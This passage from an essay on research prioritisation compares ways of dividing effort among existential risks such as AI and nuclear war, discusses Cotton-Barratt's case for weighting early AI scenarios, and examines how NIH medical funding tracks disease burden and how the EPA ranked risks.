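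Donors face a harder problem in choosing whose estimates to trust. Suppose someone trusts Ord and the superforecasters equally, and ignores the difference in their definitions. Averaging their estimates gives 5.19 percent for AI and 0.087 percent for nuclear war, a ratio of 60 to 1. Averaging the shares of funding that each set of estimates implies gives a ratio of about 11 to 1. The first method is right for someone who wants to minimise expected risk, but it lets the more pessimistic source dominate. The second divides half the money according to each source's estimates, which some philosophers prefer because long chains of reasoning are prone to error and no single view should dominate.

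A small donor may not need to choose between the two methods, because they disagree only when AI safety receives between 11 and 60 times as much effort as nuclear risk. Below that range both favour AI safety, and above it both favour nuclear risk.

### Risks that may come early

The rule gives a point of risk five years away the same weight as one fifty years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the earlier risk deserves more effort now. People will have done less work on it by the time it arrives, so with diminishing returns each extra unit of work is worth more. Future researchers can still work on the later risk, but only people working now can help with the earlier one.

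The effect can be very strong. Suppose two equally large and equally tractable risks share a budget of $20 million a year, which nobody can save or borrow against. One can strike only in five years and the other only in fifty. The best plan is to spend the whole budget on the early risk for five years, then on the later one. The early risk still receives only $100 million, compared with $900 million for the later one, so one more dollar for the early risk would be worth nine times as much as one more for the later risk.

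Cotton-Barratt applies the argument to AI safety itself. He compares work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years of 2015 with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. The value of an extra unit of work for the early scenario, relative to the later one, is

(p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁),

where the subscript 1 refers to early AI and 2 to later AI. The probability of each scenario is p, the relevance of present work to it is n, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. Present work is probably more relevant to early AI, because researchers have a better idea of what such systems will be like.

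A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on early AI therefore seemed about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, although the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

This calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work tomorrow. In a second model, by contrast, a 1 percent increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1 percent higher for ever. The comparison then depends on the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3 in favour of later AI. Multiplying by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on later AI would be about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He concludes that work for the later scenario should aim largely at bringing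 more people into the field, while work for the early scenario should deal with the technical problems directly.

He also suspects that people neglect early scenarios for a less respectable reason, which is that few want to risk their careers on them. If someone prepares for early AI and it doesn't come, its probability will seem to have been close to zero all along, and twenty years of work will look wasted.

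The early window closes in 2035, and many people now think AI is likely to arrive before then. The February 2026 questionnaire defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, and 73 percent of respondents put their even-chance date at 2035 or earlier. If someone thinks the early and later scenarios are equally likely, the first ratio is 1 instead of 0.22. If the other estimates from 2015 still held, the two models would then give 15 and 3, and both would favour early AI. The second model would favour it whenever the early scenario had more than a one in four chance, assuming that AI comes in one of the two periods.

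The other estimates may no longer hold, because people have done much more work on present-day systems since 2015. Forecasts of AGI also vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of the respondents gave median dates for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put his 10th percentile for superintelligence at 2027 and his 90th at 2195. Someone with such a wide range should still give extra weight to the early years, when an additional researcher would make the most difference.

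The argument also applies to other risks, such as nuclear war, which could happen in any year. The superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100. They expected only 8 percent of this century's extinction risk from AI to fall before 2050, whereas the AI experts expected 37 percent. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for nuclear war if a planner trusts the superforecasters, but a planner who trusts the AI experts has much more reason to spend early on AI.

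## The same rule in medical research: funding by burden of disease

Unlike existential risks, diseases cause deaths and illness that can be counted every year. Research funders can therefore compare their spending on each disease with the harm it does, and they have argued for decades about whether spending should match harm. Much of the argument concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

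In the 1990s several members of Congress suspected that NIH favoured diseases with effective lobbies. Congressman Ernest Istook worried that the diseases that cost taxpayers the most might not be getting a proportionate amount of money, Agnew reported in *Decisions, Decisions*. Senator Dan Coats told reporters that he had met families with diseases that seemed to be low priorities at NIH, and "I could not tell them why", according to California Healthline's 1998 news report *NIH*.

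### Measuring the burden of disease

The burden of a disease is the total harm it does to a population, usually in one year. The simplest measure is the number of deaths, but this gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old. Researchers also count years of life lost, the number of years that people who died could have expected to live. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) add the years people live in poor health, each counted as a fraction of a year based on the severity of the condition. For example, a death 30 years early adds 30 DALYs to the burden, and 20 years lived with a condition weighted at 0.3 add 6.

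The choice of measure can greatly change how diseases rank. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) lists figures for North America in 2004. Coronary heart disease killed 531,000 people and injuries killed 182,000, but injuries caused more lost years of life because they kill younger people. Depression directly caused only about 1,000 deaths, yet it had the highest burden in DALYs of the 29 conditions listed.

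*Setting Research Priorities at the National Institutes of Health*, a booklet NIH first published in 1997, describes what would happen if a funder used only one measure of disease burden. Counting patients would favour colds and allergies over childhood cancers. Counting deaths would neglect mental illness and arthritis, while counting economic costs would favour Alzheimer's disease over illnesses that kill quickly. A planner comparing existential risks makes a similar choice when deciding which outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

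### How closely NIH funding follows burden

Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe published the first influential comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999. They compared 1996 NIH funding for 29 conditions with several measures of burden. Funding was unrelated to the number of people with a disease or the number of new cases, and only weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. DALYs predicted funding best, but they explained only 39 percent of the variation. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their DALYs predicted. Peptic ulcers and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) received less.

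Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2006 funding and found that DALYs now explained 33 percent of the variation. The table shows some of their figures. The "expected" column shows what a disease with that burden would receive if it followed the general pattern of NIH spending. The last column shows what each disease would receive if the $11.9 billion for all 29 conditions were divided in proportion to DALYs.

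| Condition | Burden (thousand DALYs) | Actual funding | Expected funding | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583 | $2,902 million | $428 million | $253 million |
| Breast cancer | 684 | $718 million | $460 million | $297 million |
| Diabetes | 1,473 | $1,038 million | $648 million | $639 million |
| COPD | 1,647 | $67 million | $680 million | $714 million |
| Coronary heart disease | 3,048 | $398 million | $888 million | $1,322 million |
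| Injuries | 4,484 | $355 million | $1,046 million | $1,945 million |
| Depression | 4,564 | $335 million | $1,054 million | $1,979 million |

AIDS received more than eleven times its proportional share, and COPD received less than a tenth of its share.

The expected amounts rise much more slowly than burden. A disease with twice the DALYs of another typically received 1.37 times as much money, so one with ten times the DALYs received only about 2.8 times as much. A planner would divide money this way if the returns exponent η were about 2.2, which means that returns diminish much faster than they would if they were logarithmic. There is no sign that anyone at NIH chose such an exponent, but Gillum and colleagues measure underfunding against this pattern. By that standard depression was $719 million short, while a proportional division would have given it another $1.6 billion.

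*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 46 diseases and looked at changes over time. Burden in 2019 explained 29 percent of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88 percent. Diseases whose burden grew faster did not gain noticeably more funding (the correlation between the two changes was 0.08). For example, drug use disorders' share of DALYs rose by 58 percent, but their funding rose by 25 percent. Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled, although their share of DALYs stayed at about 1.8 percent.

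The 88 percent figure is weaker evidence of inertia than it seems. Most diseases kept roughly the same share of total burden between 2008 and 2019, so funding would have been stable even if NIH had followed burden exactly. Stronger evidence is that the same large mismatches between funding and burden lasted so long. In 2019 HIV/AIDS accounted for 0.4 percent of DALYs and 7.7 percent of NIH's budget, while COPD accounted for 4.5 percent of DALYs and 0.3 percent of the budget.

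Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found an even weaker relationship in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*. They compared 26 diseases, leaving out HIV/AIDS because it distorted the results. In 2019, none of their five measures of burden explained more than about 5 percent of the variation in funding.

Much of the difference from the earlier studies comes from the method. Gross, Gillum, Ballreich and their colleagues took logarithms of funding and burden, which reduces the influence of very large values, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages. In the 2006 data that Gillum and colleagues published, DALYs explain about a third of the variation in funding with logarithms but less than 1 percent without them, or about 8 percent if AIDS is left out. The newest results are therefore poor evidence that NIH has become much less responsive to burden.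 Carter and Gevorkian do find some decline within their own series, which they attribute to the new money for Alzheimer's disease.

Funding matches burden more closely when burden is measured by deaths or hospital admissions. Sampat and Buterbaugh, in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found that both were strongly related to funding. They also found some evidence that funding for clinical trials responds more to burden than funding for basic research. They suggest that applied grants act as a safety valve for political pressure, because Congress and patient groups can more easily direct them towards a particular disease.

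Results from other countries are mixed too. *National Institutes of Health* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an Australian study that found a significant relationship between funding and disease burden. A British study found that dementia and stroke received too little funding compared with cancer and heart disease.

All the American studies rely on rough estimates of spending on each disease. NIH officials told GAO that an average project counts towards five or six categories of disease or research, so the same dollar can appear several times. More than half of NIH's money also goes to basic science, which researchers can seldom assign to one disease.

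### The argument from scientific opportunity

NIH's booklet gives five funding criteria: public health needs, the quality of the proposed research, scientific opportunity, a diverse portfolio, and support for training and equipment. NIH never claimed to divide its money by burden of disease. At the senators' request, the Institute of Medicine reviewed the five criteria in *Scientific Opportunities and Public Needs* (1998) and found them reasonable.

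The main argument for not funding diseases strictly in proportion to their burden is that some offer more scientific opportunity than others. NIH writes that "not all problems are equally approachable, no matter their importance to public health." The agency considers extra money for a disease wasteful if researchers have no promising approach or if there are too few qualified people to hire. This is the argument for multiplying a problem's size by its tractability.

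The argument is sound, but it can be used to defend almost any budget unless someone estimates how much more promising one disease is than another. Under the tractability formula, if returns are logarithmic, dividing a disease's funding by its burden gives the relative tractability that would justify that funding. In 2006 NIH spent about $4,980 per DALY on AIDS, $73 on depression and $41 on COPD. If US burden were all that mattered and no one else funded research, AIDS would have to be 68 times as tractable as depression and about 120 times as tractable as COPD to justify this spending.

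Some of that gap has other explanations:

- AIDS is infectious and does far more harm outside the United States. But Gillum and colleagues found that it still received more than expected when they used worldwide burden or projections of future burden.
- Research on one disease can help with others. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV drugs prepared the way for similar treatments for hepatitis C.
- Governments can already prevent much lung disease by discouraging smoking, so new treatments may be less urgent.
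- Drug companies pay for most research in many areas of medicine, but NIH is the main funder for HIV/AIDS, so part of its spending there may fill a gap that companies leave.

Any of these could justify a large difference, but a planner would have to estimate them to know whether they justify a factor of 120.

The Institute of Medicine made a similar complaint about the whole process. Its chapter *Criteria for Priority Setting* points out that NIH did not explain how it combined different measures of burden or weighed burden against scientific opportunity. The committee accepted that funding need not match burden, but asked NIH to explain how it applied its criteria, check whether they worked, and keep better data on burden and spending.

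Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity can explain the pattern of funding. They argue that new discoveries should make different diseases promising at different times, and they find it hard to believe that the relative chances of a breakthrough have stayed the same for 11 or 21 years. The objection is good but not conclusive, because some diseases may remain easier to study for decades.

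Past funding for research on a disease can also create the opportunities that later justify more. Funding trains researchers, who develop promising ideas and apply for grants, so a neglected disease with few researchers and few ideas looks unpromising. A funder who then supports the most promising research will keep widening the funding gap between two diseases, even if they were equally tractable at the start.

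NIH's own procedures had a similar effect. In the 1990s, each of its review panels ranked the applications in one area of science, and NIH funded about the same percentage from every panel. Each area therefore had a claim to money as long as its panel existed. Grants also lasted four years on average, so only about a quarter of the money for research projects was available for new ones in any year. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that older institutes within NIH tended to have larger budgets, with a correlation of 0.64 between an institute's age and the logarithm of its budget.

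Advocacy probably matters as well. Gillum and colleagues could explain 33 percent of the variation in funding with DALYs alone, and 41 percent when they added the income of each disease's charities. But charities may raise more money for diseases on which researchers are making progress, so this doesn't prove that advocacy affected funding.

### Did money that followed burden achieve more?

There is little direct evidence on whether research money achieves more when it is allocated by burden of disease. *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009) compares eight areas of medicine between 1995 and 2005. Total funding, including money from industry, correlated fairly well with burden in rich countries (0.70). But the areas with more funding did not have more new drugs approved.

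This result is weak evidence against allocating funds by burden of disease. With only eight areas, even a moderate relationship between funding and approvals could easily go unnoticed. Research often takes more than ten years to produce a drug, so funding from those years may have led to approvals after 2005. The comparison also doesn't show what a different division of the same money would have achieved.

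Heart disease is a more encouraging case. NIH made it a priority in the 1940s because of its burden, and progress was slow at first. Researchers later linked the disease to cholesterol, smoking and high blood pressure, which led to new drugs and advice, and death rates fell sharply. A funder looking only for quick opportunities might have given up early. But NIH chose this example to show its own success, and a fair test would also include high-burden diseases on which decades of research achieved little.

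Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes how, during the Second World War, a US government committee set medical research priorities with the military and directed scientists towards urgent problems. The work led to the mass production of penicillin and to new treatments for malaria. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, emphasised that many of these advances depended on basic research from before the war. He wanted peacetime funders to let scientists choose their own problems, and NIH largely adopted that approach. Directing research towards needs can therefore work well when the basic science is ready, which is a reason to consider scientific opportunity as well as need.

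Success also makes a field look overfunded. Conditions affecting newborn babies were the second most underfunded of the 29 conditions in 1996 and the third most overfunded in 2006. Over that decade, their funding only kept pace with NIH's budget, but their burden fell by 55 percent. Someone who looked only at the 2006 figures might have concluded that NIH was wasting money on them. Whether NIH should then have moved the money depends on how much more of the burden research could remove, and on whether the old burden would return if the work stopped.

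### Worst things first

American environmental regulators had a similar argument at about the same time. In *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 experts and managers at the Environmental Protection Agency compared the risks from 31 environmental problems. The agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' judgements. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, received little attention despite being a serious risk, while hazardous waste sites received a great deal of attention for a smaller risk. In 1990 the agency's Science Advisory Board recommended that it concentrate on the best opportunities to reduce risk.

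People called tackling the largest risks first "worst things first". Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, held a conference on the idea in 1992, and Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding published the papers in 1994 as *Worst Things First?*. Several critics wanted to start from solutions instead of problems. Mary O'Brien argued that people should compare the alternatives to a harmful activity rather than rank the harms. Barry Commoner, a biologist, wanted to prevent pollution by changing how industry makes things, and Nicholas Ashford wanted regulation to encourage better technology. Robert Bullard, a sociologist, objected that a ranking by total risk can hide how much of the danger falls on poor and minority communities.

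Ranking problems and ranking solutions can lead to different priorities. Suppose one problem causes 10 units of harm and another causes 3. For the same cost, the best available measure against each problem would remove 5 percent of the first or half of the second. A regulator who starts with the worst problem prevents 0.5 units of harm, while one who starts with the best solution prevents 1.5. Some solutions also reduce several problems at once. Unleaded petrol, for example, reduced lead poisoning and allowed cars to use catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins.

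The critics were right that size alone is a poor guide to action, but ranking solutions still requires an estimate of each problem's size. In the example, we need the figures of 10 and 3 to know that the second measure is better. The Science Advisory Board had already advised looking for the best opportunities to reduce risk, so the two sides disagreed less than the slogan suggests.

Starting from solutions also suits regulators better than research funders. A regulator can often choose among existing technologies, whereas researchers are looking for solutions that don't exist yet. If funders supported only problems with a known solution, a large problem without one would receive no research and would probably remain unsolved.

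### What carries over to existential risks

The argument is almost the same for diseases and existential risks. In both cases, the proportional rule is a starting point, and anyone who departs from it should be able to say how much the tractabilities differ. Suppose 60, 50 and 30 researchers work on existential risks of 10, 3 and 1 percentage points, respectively. If returns are logarithmic and each risk is researched separately, this division is right only if the smallest risk is five times as tractable as the largest. Its defenders can then give reasons for that ratio instead of simply calling the smallest risk promising.

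With existential risks, as with diseases, past funding tends to become a reason for similar funding later. If a shortage of talented people is a reason to spend less on AI safety grants now, it is also a reason to spend more on training. Otherwise the shortage could keep the field small however large the risk is.

Researchers can look for a general pattern across 46 diseases and notice the exceptions, but a list of five or six existential risks is too short for that. Medical researchers can also run repeated trials, which isn't possible for methods of preventing human extinction. If NIH overestimates the opportunity in one disease, it may in principle see disappointing results and correct the mistake within a decade or two.

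The most important difference is that medical funders can measure the size of each problem. Critics of NIH can reasonably trust burden more than opportunity, because burden is estimated from records of deaths and illness, while opportunity is a matter of scientists' opinion. For most existential risks, both size and tractability are matters of opinion, so a planner can't favor proportional shares merely because size is better known.
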